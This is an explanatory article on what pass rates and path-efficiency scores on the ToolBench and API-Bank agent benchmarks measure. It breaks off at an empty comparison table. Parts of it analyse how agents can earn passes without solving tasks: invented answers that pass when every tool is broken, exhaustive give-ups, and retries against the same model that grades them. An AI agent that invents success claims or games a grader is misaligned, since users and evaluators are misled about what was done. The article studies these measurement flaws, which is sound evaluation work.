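# What pass rates and path-efficiency scores on ToolBench and API-Bank measure

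## How tool-using agents work and how the two benchmarks test them

A large language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot look up today's weather, change a booking or query a company's database. Developers let it do these things by connecting it to tools, which are external functions or web services that the model calls by name, with arguments, and that return a result. Most of these tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which one program uses to request data or an action from another, and researchers use "tool" and "API" almost interchangeably. An agent is a model together with the program that runs its calls and returns the results to it.

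ToolBench and API-Bank are benchmarks for tool-using agents. Each is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. A team based mostly at Tsinghua University released ToolBench in 2023, and a team based mostly at Alibaba released API-Bank the same year. Agents have changed a good deal since then. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from prompting unmodified models, to training them on examples of tool use, to reinforcement learning. It also describes how tests moved from checking single calls to checking completed tasks, and then to environments that the agent's own actions change. Researchers still use both older benchmarks. *ToolGate* (2026) reports results on ToolBench, and *RubricRefine* (2026) and *LifeMem* (2026) report results on API-Bank.

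### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which developers specify which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, the model emits a structured request, and ordinary code, rather than the model, carries it out and puts the result back into the conversation. The model then reads the result and either makes another call or writes its answer. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools or the program reaches a step limit, which *LifeMem*, for instance, sets at five for API-Bank.

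A request from RestBench, a smaller benchmark of the same year, is short enough to follow all the way through. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RestGPT*, built RestBench on the public APIs of the film database TMDB and the music service Spotify, and had experts write down a correct sequence of calls for every request. This recorded sequence is the reference path (the paper calls it the gold path). For the request "Who is the director of today's most trending movie?" it has two calls, one for the list of trending titles and one for a film's credits. An agent that follows it works like this:

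1. The program sends the model the request along with descriptions of the available tools, of which RestBench keeps 54 for TMDB. A description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the parameters it takes.
2. The model issues a call to `GET /trending/{media_type}/{time_window}`, filling in "movie" and "day".
3. The program sends the call to TMDB and passes back the response, a list of films with an id number for each.
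4. The model takes the id of the film at the top of the list and issues a call to `GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits`.
5. The program passes back the cast and crew. The model picks out the director, makes no further call and answers.

The second call needs an id that only the first call can supply. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes single-step agents, which write all their calls at once, from multi-step agents, which write each call after seeing the last result. The trending-movie request needs a multi-step agent, because a single-step agent would have to guess the id. Song and colleagues print one failed attempt in which the user wants a photo from an episode of *The Witcher*, and the agent makes up an id for the series instead of searching for it.

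The program around the model also affects the results. It controls how much of a long response the model sees, how many steps an attempt may take and whether the model may abandon a bad start and try another route. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and this program together. A score on either benchmark therefore reflects both, and the same model can score higher or lower in a different program.

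### ToolBench

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) set out to train and test models on many real web services. They first collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish services for other developers to call. They then discarded APIs that did not work, responded slowly, or returned error messages or raw web pages, which left 16,464.

RapidAPI groups related APIs into packages, and Qin and colleagues call each package a "tool". A weather tool, for example, might have one API for the forecast and another for past temperatures. ToolBench has 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs. A "single-tool" request uses one tool but usually several of its APIs.

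ChatGPT wrote the requests. The team sampled a handful of APIs, gave ChatGPT their documentation along with three human-written examples, and had it produce ten requests that those APIs could serve, each with a list of the relevant ones. The prompt rules out requests that need only one API call and sets a range of two to five APIs per request. It also tells ChatGPT to invent whatever details the calls require, such as street addresses or company names, and to avoid naming the APIs outright. An automatic filter then removed requests whose list of relevant APIs included any from outside the sample. Nearly 200,000 requests survived, in three groups:

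- I1, single-tool requests, where all the APIs come from one package (87,413 requests).
- I2, multi-tool requests within a category. The APIs come from two to five packages in the same one of RapidAPI's 49 broad categories, such as sports or finance, with at most three APIs from each package (84,815 requests).
- I3, multi-tool requests within a collection. The sampling works as in I2, but the packages share one of RapidAPI's 500 or so narrower collections, which can cut across categories (25,251 requests).

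Most of this material is training data. ChatGPT also searched for a working sequence of calls for each request, and the team trained its own model, ToolLLaMA, on the 126,486 requests for which ChatGPT found one. The test requests fall into six sets, each named for its group and for what is new relative to the training data. I1-Inst. has new requests for packages that appear in training, I1-Tool has requests for new packages from categories that appear in training, and I1-Cat. has requests for packages from categories that don't. I2 has an Inst. set and a Cat. set, and I3 has only an Inst. set. The model ends every attempt by calling a special function, "Finish", to either submit a final answer or give up.

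ChatGPT wrote each request to fit tools that the team had already chosen, which matters when interpreting the scores because people ordinarily have a need first and then look for something that meets it. Qin and colleagues reversed this order on purpose, to cover as many APIs and combinations as possible. They drew the tools for I2 and I3 from related packages because random combinations rarely suit a natural request, but some combinations still seem forced. In the example request from their own multi-tool prompt, a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston for the party.

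Because ChatGPT wrote the requests from APIs on RapidAPI, the mix of requests reflects what developers publish there and is little evidence of what people ask assistants to do. Writing requests this way also makes choosing tools easier. In the main experiments, the agent receives the same APIs that ChatGPT used to write the request, so some tool on the list should match each part of it. A separate test requires finding the APIs in the full pool. It is less certain that the live service will return anything useful, because ChatGPT made up the addresses and names in the requests.

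### API-Bank

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of tools that its team controlled completely. Engineers spent 98 person-days writing 73 working tools for everyday tasks such as setting reminders, booking hotels and managing accounts. Tools that change data act on databases that start each test with the same contents. Tools that fetch outside information, such as a search engine, return results that the team recorded in advance. A call therefore gives the same result now as it did in 2023, which nobody can guarantee for a live service on RapidAPI.

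People wrote API-Bank's test dialogues. Two computer science students discussed how to annotate each one, and two more annotators checked it. The team discarded 21.5% of the first 400 and kept 314, which contain 753 API calls. The dialogues fall into three levels, based on interviews with more than 500 prospective users. These users differed in whether they had two or three tools in mind or hundreds, and in whether they preferred to go step by step or state a complicated request once.

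- Call (214 dialogues). The prompt describes a few tools, and the agent has to call the right one correctly.
- Retrieve+Call (50 dialogues). The agent does not know which tools exist. It has to search for one with keywords and then call it, and each of the user's queries needs a single tool.
- Plan+Retrieve+Call (50 dialogues). The user states a complex request in one go. The agent has to break it into steps, then search for a tool and call it at each step.

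An example of the third level is a request for a financial analyst's monthly after-tax salary. The agent searches for a salary tool, calls it, searches for a tax tool, and calls that with the salary from the first. The path has four calls, two of which are searches.

API-Bank's annotators started from sampled tools and imagined a query to suit them, the same order of work as in ToolBench. RestBench's experts also brainstormed requests for given combinations of APIs. API-Bank differs from ToolBench in that, at its two upper levels, a person first judged whether the sampled tools could together meet a complex need, and continued only if they could.

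Papers report different sizes for API-Bank. The API-Bank paper's conclusion gives totals of 2,202 dialogues and 2,211 APIs, which include a training set generated by ChatGPT. Qin and colleagues list 53 tools and 568 calls, probably from an earlier version. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) gives 53 tools and 399 tasks at the first level. These tasks are most likely individual calls, since that level has only 214 dialogues.

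Two different benchmarks are called ToolBench. Xu and colleagues published theirs in May 2023, and it shares only its subject with the RapidAPI collection of Qin and colleagues. It consists of eight tasks, among them weather queries, trip booking and Google Sheets, with roughly 100 test cases each. For most tasks, it runs the agent's calls and checks the outcome. Li and colleagues had to label the two benchmarks ToolBench1 and ToolBench2 in their comparison, and *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) has since added ToolBench-X. Scores from these benchmarks are not comparable. The number of APIs is the quickest way to tell which one a paper used, since the benchmark of Qin and colleagues has over 16,000 and that of Xu and colleagues has 232.

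### What a score can grade

A benchmark can check four things about an agent's attempt at a task: each individual call, the path (the ordered sequence of calls), the final answer, and the end state (the condition of the databases or accounts after the agent stops). These checks often agree, but when they don't, whether the agent gets credit depends on which ones the benchmark uses.

To grade a single call, a grader compares it with the call an annotator recorded at the same point. For the trending-movie request, a grader could check that the first call queries the trending list for films trending today. API-Bank's main measure grades individual calls in this way. This check takes little effort and shows exactly where an error lies, but an agent can get one call right and still fail the request.

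A path check covers the whole sequence of calls. Song and colleagues chose it for RestBench partly because the top trending film changes from day to day, so a fixed answer would go out of date, while the way to find the answer stays the same. The reference path for the film request names the two API endpoints but doesn't specify their parameters, so an agent that asks for the week's trending films instead of the day's would follow the same path and might name the wrong director. An agent can also reach the right answer by a route that differs from the reference path. Qin and colleagues recorded no reference paths for ToolBench's test requests because they considered the number of possible routes unlimited and because RapidAPI's services keep changing.

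An agent can make sensible calls and still give a wrong final answer. In another failed attempt from Song and colleagues, a Spotify user asks for the name of the song that is playing. The agent's first call returns the title, but the agent then makes a needless second call, mistakes the album's name for the song's and reports that. Similarly, the calls in API-Bank's salary example are correct, but the closing reply gives $70,000 as the monthly pay after tax on a salary of $100,000, which looks like a yearly figure. A right answer also does not prove that the agent used its tools, since the model may remember the fact. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests for this with tools that return a value that conflicts with what the model probably learned in training, so the answer shows which one it relied on.

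The end state matters when the user wants something done. Another RestBench request is for a Spotify playlist named "Love Mariah" with three Mariah Carey songs on it, and the most direct test is to check the account afterwards. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked, where success depends only on whether the reservation exists in the database. The film question doesn't change any database, so a grader can't use the end state to check the answer. Many real requests call for both an action and a truthful report of it, so *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives a pass only if the system's state and the answer to the user are both right.

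ToolBench has no recorded answer or path to compare an attempt with, so a second language model, called the judge, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge's rules cover both the final answer and what the tools returned along the way.

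## What counts as a pass on ToolBench

An attempt can pass on ToolBench even if the user doesn't get what they asked for. In an appendix to the ToolLLM paper, Qin and colleagues list ten possible outcomes of an attempt and label each a pass, a fail or unsure. Six are passes, and the request is solved in only two of them.

### The judge's rules

The judge, a version of ChatGPT, first decides whether the request is solvable with the tools on the agent's list. A request is solvable if at least one of the tools might help, so a request with several parts can qualify even if the tools are relevant to only one of them. It is unsolvable if none of the tools is relevant, or if the request contains invalid details such as a bad email address. The judge then checks whether the agent submitted a final answer or gave up, and what the tools returned. ToolBench collects at least four verdicts on each attempt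 and uses the majority verdict.

| Solvable? | How the attempt ends | What happened | Label | Request solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Gives up | Agent tried all the tools extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass | No |
| Yes | Gives up | Agent called only a few tools, or got valid information | Fail | No |
| Yes | Answers | Answer completely resolves the request | Pass | Yes |
| Yes | Answers | Agent tried all the tools and got nothing valid; answer is a refusal or doesn't resolve the request | Pass | No |
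| Yes | Answers | Tools returned valid information; answer is incomplete or a refusal | Fail | No |
| Yes | Answers | Judge can't tell whether the answer resolves the request | Unsure | Unknown |
| No | Gives up | Anything | Pass | No |
| No | Answers | Answer is a refusal | Pass | No |
| No | Answers | Answer resolves the request after all | Pass | Yes |
| No | Answers | Agent invents a success | Fail | No |

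Whether an agent passes can depend on which tools are working. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user organising a film festival who wants a Vimeo search for award-winning films, a list of people to invite as judges, and a streaming link for a specific YouTube video. The agent had three Vimeo tools, all of which were down, and one YouTube tool. The paper's model, TP-LLaMA, tried two of the Vimeo tools, got errors, fetched the YouTube link and submitted it as the final answer. This fails under the rules in the table, because one tool returned valid information and the answer covers only part of the request. If the YouTube tool had also been down, an agent that tried all four tools and then gave up would have passed, although the user would have received nothing.

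The rules also leave gaps. If a request is solvable and an agent calls one tool, gets an error and apologizes without trying the others, no row fits, because the agent has not tried every tool and no tool has returned anything valid. The rules also treat invented answers inconsistently. These fail when the request is unsolvable, but when the request is solvable and every tool is broken, an agent that has tried all the tools passes with an invented answer, because the answer literally "does not resolve the original instruction".

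### Why an unsolved request can pass

These rules make more sense given that ToolBench runs on live services and has no reference paths. A tool that worked when ChatGPT wrote a request might be gone by the time an agent called it. If every unavailable tool counted against the agent, scores would fall as services closed, even if agents were no worse. Passing an agent that tries everything and then reports failure partly avoids this problem. It also favors admitting failure over inventing an answer, which most users would want.

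Qin and colleagues call the pass rate a basic requirement for tool use. It measures whether a model can carry out a request within a limited budget. They did not present it as a full measure of ability, and they added a win rate, which compares two attempts at the same request, to measure how well an agent carries it out.

The pass rate counts both solved requests and excusable failures as passes, but a developer choosing an agent needs to know the two separately. Qin and colleagues report a pass rate of 66.7% for their own model, ToolLLaMA, but that figure doesn't show how many requests the model solved.

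### Other versions of the rule

Papers that report a "ToolBench pass rate" do not all use the rules in the table. According to Chen and colleagues, the original 2023 release used a much simpler rule: an attempt passed if it ended in a final answer within the step limit. They applied this rule with a limit of 200 actions and rejected answers that contained words such as "sorry" or "apologize". TP-LLaMA's partial answer to the film festival request passes under this rule. An agent that tries every tool and then says "I'm sorry, the tools are unavailable" fails, although it passes under the rule in the appendix.

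Descriptions of the revised rule also differ. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which an attempt without a final answer always fails, so giving up never earns a pass. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a calculation in which any answer to an unsolvable request passes, even one that falsely claims success, and a random draw decides many of the unsure cases. These accounts probably reflect different releases of the scoring code.

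The choice of rule can change a result considerably. Under the original rule, Chen and colleagues found a pass rate of 65% for TP-LLaMA and 49% for ToolLLaMA. Under the revised rule, with gpt-3.5-turbo-16k as the judge, the rates were 36% and 32%. They attribute the smaller gap partly to the change of rule, because TP-LLaMA tends to submit partial answers where ToolLLaMA gives up, and partial answers are more likely to pass under the original rule. The other reason they give is that they had to rerun the test through accounts with tight usage limits, which reduced the number of valid samples, especially among the complex requests where TP-LLaMA does best.

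### Two formulas for the pass rate

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, reduced ToolBench's scoring to a formula and proposed a stricter one. They sort attempts into three groups. In the non-solvable group, the judge thinks that the tools on the agent's list cannot meet the request. The rest are solved or unsolved. The ToolBench formula is then:

pass rate = (non-solvable + solved) / (non-solvable + solved + unsolved)

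This is coarser than the rules in the appendix, since it has no unsure label and passes every non-solvable request, but it agrees with the calculation that Guo and colleagues describe. Du and colleagues replaced it with a solved-only formula:

pass rate = solved / (solved + unsolved)

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, of which the judge labels 10 solved, 30 unsolved and 60 non-solvable. The agent solved 10% of all the tasks, but the ToolBench formula gives a pass rate of (60 + 10) / 100, or 70%. The solved-only formula excludes the non-solvable tasks and gives 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%.

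If *u* is the share of tasks that the judge labels non-solvable and *s* is the share of the remaining tasks that the agent solves, the ToolBench formula equals *u* + (1 − *u*)*s*. This has two consequences:

- Real differences between agents look smaller. If another agent solves 18 of the same 40 tasks instead of 10, its solved-only score is 45% instead of 25%, but its ToolBench score rises only from 70% to 78%.
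- Worse tools can raise the score. Suppose an agent picks its own tools and picks badly, so that the judge labels 80 tasks non-solvable, 5 solved and 15 unsolved. Its solved-only score is still 25%, but its ToolBench score is 85%, although it solved half as many tasks.

Du and colleagues took the second of these to its extreme by choosing the tools for each request at random. ToolBench has over 16,000 tools, so a few chosen at random are rarely relevant to the request. The judge considers only the tools on the list, so it labelled nearly all the requests non-solvable. Each of those counted as a pass, which brought the pass rate to 99.0%. GPT-4 with the right tools, the best agent in Qin and colleagues' main results, had scored 71.1%.

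In most of Qin and colleagues' comparisons, every agent received the same tools, so the same requests should have been non-solvable for all of them. If so, the ToolBench formula narrows the gaps between agents but keeps their order, and the scores can still be informative despite the 99.0%. The formula can reverse the order when agents find their own tools, or when the judge gives different solvability labels to the same request.

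Under the solved-only formula, Du and colleagues skip the solvability check and have the judge mark every attempt solved or unsolved. If the 60 non-solvable tasks in the example above were left in, they would all count as unsolved and the agent would score 10%. Du and colleagues therefore reviewed ToolBench's 1,100 test requests by hand and kept 632. They removed requests that lacked essential information, such as a phone number, or contained fake details, such as web addresses that don't exist. They also removed requests that named a specific API, which they considered unrealistic, and those that were too broad to evaluate.

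An agent may well be able to solve a request that names an API, so the 632 are not simply the solvable part of ToolBench. The filter probably removed some tasks that a GPT-4 agent using ToolLLM's search component had solved. That agent scored 32.2% on the full set and 31.8% on the filtered set, whereas removing only unsolvable tasks would have raised its score. Du and colleagues' own agent did score higher on the filtered set, at 58.2% compared with 44.8% on the full set, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

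### How the search budget enters the score

An agent's pass rate also depends on how many chances it gets. Qin and colleagues compared three ways of running the same model, ChatGPT:

- ReACT follows a single line. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it answers or gives up. An early mistake can derail the whole attempt, for example by trapping the model in a loop of faulty calls.
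- DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree) lets the agent abandon a branch. When the model gives up on a line, the program returns to an earlier point, lists what the model already tried from there and asks for something different.
- ReACT@N runs ReACT repeatedly until the total cost matches that of DFSDT, and counts a pass if any of the runs finds a valid solution.

DFSDT makes fewer model calls than a textbook depth-first search, which would generate several possible next steps and rank them before choosing one. If a language model compares the steps in pairs, ranking *n* steps takes on the order of *n* log *n* extra calls. Qin and colleagues left out the ranking because they found that the step the model produced first was usually the best. If the agent never abandons a branch, DFSDT works exactly like ReACT and makes the same number of calls.

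The pass rates for ChatGPT in 2023, in percent, were:

| Method | I1 (one package) | I2 (same category) | I3 (same collection) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ReACT@N | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| DFSDT | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

These models are long out of date, and the figures are useful now only for what they show about the scoring. Repeating ReACT (ReACT@N) added 9.2 points, and DFSDT added another 19.3 with the same amount of computation. If repeated runs succeeded independently of each other, two runs at 35.3% would reach about 58%. ReACT@N reached only 44.5%, so ReACT mostly failed on the same requests each time. Qin and colleagues conclude that DFSDT can handle complex requests that ReACT can't, however often it runs, and the large gains on I2 and I3 are consistent with this.

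The pass rules suggest another possible reason for the gain. An agent can pass without solving the request if it tries every tool, but it fails if it gives up after a few calls. DFSDT makes agents try more, so some of its extra passes could be for requests they never solved. Qin and colleagues do not report how many of the passes were solved requests, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

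Later tests give some support to this explanation. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the 200 requests of I1-Inst., three times with a single-line method and three times with depth-first search. The pass rate averaged 34.0% for the single line and 50.7% for the search. But the judge marked only slightly more answers per run as solved with the search, about 20 compared with 18, while the number of requests it labelled unsolvable rose from about 31 to about 60, although the requests were the same. Most of the extra passes evidently came from those labels. Many of the services had stopped working by then, so solved requests probably made up a larger share of the passes in 2023.

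Du and colleagues also ran single-line and DFSDT agents with the tools that ToolBench lists for each request, and scored them with the solved-only formula. Their results differ from those of Qin and colleagues in level and partly in order:

| Agent | Qin and colleagues, ToolBench's rules | Du and colleagues, solved-only formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DFSDT | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 66.7% | 25.6% |
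| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), DFSDT | 64.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4, single line | 57.2% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), single line | 40.2% | 28.3% |

For ChatGPT, the gain from search is 24.6 points under ToolBench's rules and 5.2 points under the solved-only formula. For GPT-4, it falls from 13.9 points to 9.3. ToolLLaMA also drops from just above ChatGPT to well below it. The formula can't account for all of these changes, because Du and colleagues also used a different judge, a filtered set of requests and a later state of the services. They also capped DFSDT at ten tool calls, which limits how much search can help. Search still raised the solved-only scores of both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it helped them solve more requests as well as make more thorough attempts at those they failed.

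### What the extra budget buys

*EcoAct* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the cost of each request alongside the pass rate, using GPT-4o, the filtered requests of Du and colleagues and the solved-only scoring script. Of the 38 I3 requests, ReACT passed 7 (18.4%) at an average of 10.7 cents per request, and DFSDT passed 11 (28.9%) at 44.3 cents. That works out to about 58 cents per solved request with ReACT and about $1.53 with DFSDT, or about $3.20 for each of the four additional requests DFSDT solved. Four requests are too few for a precise estimate, but the I2 results show a similar pattern, with ReACT passing 20.5% at 6.7 cents per request and DFSDT passing 31.8% at 30.8 cents.

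Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. A developer with a few difficult and valuable requests might pay four times as much for 50% more solutions, while a company with millions of routine requests might not. Readers can't judge this trade from a pass rate reported without its cost. Pass rates can also mislead when budgets differ. In the results of Qin and colleagues, ChatGPT with DFSDT passed 64.8%, ahead of the stronger GPT-4 with ReACT at 57.2%.

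When an agent may retry, the pass rate measures how often it reaches a passing outcome within its budget, not how often its first line of action works. ReACT@N is similar to what other benchmarks call pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, except that the number of attempts depends on the budget. A user benefits from ReACT@N only if someone picks out the run that worked. DFSDT is closer to practical use because the agent decides when to stop and submits one answer.

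The budget varies widely between papers. Du and colleagues allowed ten tool calls, while Chen and colleagues allowed 200 actions. Under the 200-action limit, TP-LLaMA averaged 22.6 steps in attempts that reached an ending, and a version without its final training stage averaged 32.1. Pass rates from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same model and formula.

Retries are also safer in some tasks than in others. If the calls on an abandoned branch only looked something up, the harm is mostly wasted time and money. But if the agent has already sent a message or booked a room, returning to an earlier point in the conversation doesn't undo it. Qin and colleagues warn the model in its prompt that changes of state are irreversible, but the pass rules don't penalize side effects on an abandoned branch.

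### How later work uses the term

Later papers still use the name "pass rate" but have moved towards stricter definitions. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) takes its measure from Qin and colleagues, but an attempt passes only if a majority of five GPT-4o verdicts find that the final response solves the request. About a third of its 1,749 requests lack a tool they need, and another third leave out necessary information. The paper measures separately whether the agent notices what is missing, so correctly reporting a missing tool earns credit on that measure but does not count as solving the request. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) uses only the 765 ToolBench requests that Guo and colleagues had identified as solvable.

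Undeserved passes still occur on newer tool-calling benchmarks. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 attempts on four of them and found that the official verdict was wrong in 92. The errors included both passes for incomplete tasks and failures for completed ones. In their own benchmark, they let the agent correct a failed call within a fixed limit and record completion on the first attempt separately from completion after a repair. A similar split on ToolBench would report how often the first branch solves the request alongside how often the whole search does.

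## Why the same agent gets different pass rates

An agent's pass rate can change even when its answers stay the same. The ToolBench team released recordings of its agents' attempts, and *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) regraded them with a newer judge, GPT-4o. GPT-4 with tree search (the DFSDT method) scored 18.5%, compared with the 71.1% Qin and colleagues had reported. ToolLLaMA with tree search scored 8.2%, compared with 66.7% originally.

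Guo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is a much stricter judge than the ChatGPT model used in 2023. They also changed the scoring rule, counting only requests determined beforehand to be solvable and giving no credit for excusable failures. They report that the ranking of the models stayed the same, which is true of GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA when both use the same method. However, ToolLLaMA with tree search beat GPT-4 without it in 2023 but scored well below it in the new evaluation.

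When an agent's pass rate differs between two papers, the judge, the requests and the state of the tools usually all differ too. Each can change the score by ten points or more.

### How often judges agree with people

Three teams checked their judges against human labels:

| Team | What people and the judge labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Whether an attempt passes under ToolBench's rules; 300 requests for each of three tree-search agents | ChatGPT 87.1% |
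| Du and colleagues | Whether an answer solves the request; answers by their agent AnyTool to I1-Inst. requests | GPT-3.5 73.9%, GPT-4 96.5% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Whether an answer solves the request; 50 answers | GPT-3.5 68%, GPT-4 Turbo 74% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Whether a request is solvable; 100 requests | GPT-3.5 65%, Claude 2 71%, GPT-4 Turbo 80%, Gemini Pro 82% |

Qin and colleagues' 87.1% and Du and colleagues' 73.9% are not directly comparable, although the judge appears to be the same, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Qin and colleagues used ToolBench's rules, which pass an attempt that tries every broken tool and then gives up, and people and a model can easily agree on that. Du and colleagues asked only whether the answer solved the request. Qin and colleagues also took the majority of at least four verdicts, which removes some random errors, and the two studies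 used attempts by different agents.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on the share of passes in the sample. A judge that passed everything would agree with people as often as people pass an attempt. The agents that Qin and colleagues used had pass rates of 65% to 71%, so if people passed attempts at about the same rate, such a judge could reach roughly two-thirds agreement. GPT-4 marked 52% of AnyTool's I1-Inst. answers as solved, so under the same assumption, passing everything there would produce only about 50% agreement.

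GPT-4 agreed with people 96.5% of the time in one study, but GPT-4 Turbo agreed only 74% of the time in another. This gap is harder to explain because both models answered the same kind of question. The 74% is based on 50 answers, so its margin of error runs from about 60% to 84%, and chance alone is unlikely to account for the difference. The answers in the second study were probably harder to grade. Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo is a much better judge than GPT-3.5, but the two differed by only three answers out of 50 on whether an answer solves the request. The evidence is stronger for solvability and for choosing the better of two attempts. On the latter, GPT-4 Turbo matched people 78% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 56%.

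If a judge disagrees with people on 3.5% of attempts, its pass rate can differ from theirs by at most 3.5 points. At 73.9% agreement, the limit is about 26 points. The actual gap is smaller if the judge wrongly passes attempts about as often as it wrongly fails them, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether it does. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Qin and colleagues found that experts often disagreed about which of two attempts was better, since some preferred a quick answer from a few tools and others preferred an agent that cross-checked with many.

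### One set of requests, six sets of labels

The ChatGPT judge was also unreliable at deciding which requests are solvable. Guo and colleagues printed its labels for each of the six I1-Inst. runs mentioned earlier, which all used GPT-3.5 with the same 200 requests and the same tools:

| Run | Requests labelled unsolvable | Answers labelled solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line, run 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
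| Single line, run 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Single line, run 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Tree search, run 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Tree search, run 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Tree search, run 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

The number of requests judged unsolvable varied by 17 between runs of the single-line method, which can change the pass rate by up to 8.5 points. The difference between methods is larger, and the lowest count for tree search (54) is well above the highest for the single-line method (40). Random errors would not produce such a consistent difference, so something about the tree-search attempts probably affected how the judge classified the requests.

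The labels explain the direction of the change better than they explain the exact scores. In the first two runs, the reported pass rate is one or two points higher than the rate calculated from the labels, even if every unsure case counts as a pass.

Guo and colleagues fixed the solvability labels so that they wouldn't change between evaluations. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each labelled all 1,100 test requests, and the team kept those that "more than two" of the three models considered solvable, which taken literally means all three. GPT-4 Turbo then graded only the answers. The resulting score, the solvable pass rate, is the main measure of their benchmark, StableToolBench.

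Tree search still scored higher on this measure. GPT-3.5 scored 63.0% with tree search and 46.6% with a single line, GPT-4 scored 58.5% and 48.2%, and ToolLLaMA scored 46.6% and 33.9%. The solvability labels therefore don't fully explain the advantage of search. The old rules may still have inflated it, since the gap for GPT-3.5 on I1-Inst. was 16.7 points under those rules and 8.1 points with fixed labels, although the tools had also changed by then.

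The paper's description of the score almost certainly contains a mistake. It gives a solved answer 1 point, an unsolved answer 0.5 and an unsure one 0, which would reward a clear failure more than a possible success. The results don't fit these weights. Single-line ToolLLaMA scored 25.2% on I2-Inst., which would be possible under these weights only if the judge had marked at least about half of its answers unsure. In the six runs above, the judge marked 5% to 11% of answers unsure. The team probably meant 0.5 for unsure and 0 for unsolved. Even then, a solvable pass rate is not quite the share of requests solved, because an agent with 10% unsure answers gains five percentage points from them.

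### When the judge also decides on retries

AnyTool uses GPT-4 both to decide when the agent should retry and to grade its final answer for the benchmark. If GPT-4 judges that an answer doesn't resolve the request, the agent looks for more tools and tries again, with the reason for the failure added to its prompts. This continues until GPT-4 accepts an answer or the retries run out. The agent retries an average of 4.6 times per request.

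This arrangement gives the agent several chances to have a wrong answer accepted. Suppose GPT-4 accepts 5% of wrong answers and the agent can't solve a particular request. An agent with one attempt gets an undeserved pass 5% of the time. An agent that makes up to five attempts and stops at the first acceptance gets one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the errors are independent and the grader repeats the reviewer's mistake.

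The human check by Du and colleagues limits this problem on I1-Inst. because it used AnyTool's own final answers. The 96.5% agreement corresponds to 111 of the set's 115 requests, so false acceptances can have added at most 3.5 points. They report no such check for the multi-tool sets, where they also measured the effect of retries. As judged by GPT-4, retries raised the number of requests AnyTool solved from 6 to 24 of the 38 in I3, and from 21 to 63 of the 107 in I2-Inst. Without retries, AnyTool did worse on both sets than a GPT-4 agent that was given ToolBench's listed tools.

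Much of the gain is probably real, since each retry brings in new tools, and a deployed assistant could have a reviewer too. But the agents AnyTool was compared with had no reviewer, and AnyTool's reviewer was GPT-4, the same model that graded all the agents. Grading the same answers with a different model, or with people, would show how much of the lead depends on using GPT-4 as the grader.

### Which requests count

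StableToolBench and AnyTool both dropped requests that seemed impossible, but they kept different numbers from each of ToolBench's six test sets:

| Test set | Original | Kept by Guo and colleagues | Kept by Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | 200 | 163 | 115 |
| I1-Tool | 200 | 158 | 132 |
| I1-Cat. | 200 | 153 | 142 |
| I2-Inst. | 200 | 106 | 107 |
| I2-Cat. | 200 | 124 | 98 |
| I3-Inst. | 100 | 61 | 38 |
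| Total | 1,100 | 765 | 632 |

Guo and colleagues asked three models whether the tools on a request's list were enough to solve it. This is stricter than the original rule, which counted a request as solvable if one tool was potentially helpful. The models matched human judgments on only 71% to 82% of solvability questions, so the 765 requests they kept probably include some impossible ones, and the 335 they discarded probably include some solvable ones. Du and colleagues instead reviewed the requests by hand and asked whether any APIs in the whole pool could solve them.

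A filter can also favour one agent over another. On the full I3 set, AnyTool solved 32 of 100 requests, and a GPT-4 agent that used ToolLLM's search component solved 8. On the 38 requests that remained after filtering, AnyTool solved 24 and the other agent 1. AnyTool's pass rate thus nearly doubled to 63.2%, while the other agent's fell to 2.6%, widening the gap from 24 points to about 61. If these were the same runs, the filter removed seven of the eight requests that the other agent had solved.

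Both papers average the six sets with equal weight, so a request in a small set affects the headline figure more than a request in a large one. In Du and colleagues' filtered data, one I3 request moves the average almost four times as much as one I1-Cat. request.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 change places

These choices are enough to change which of two well-known models looks better. All the scores below are for tree search with the tools that ToolBench lists for each request:

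| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
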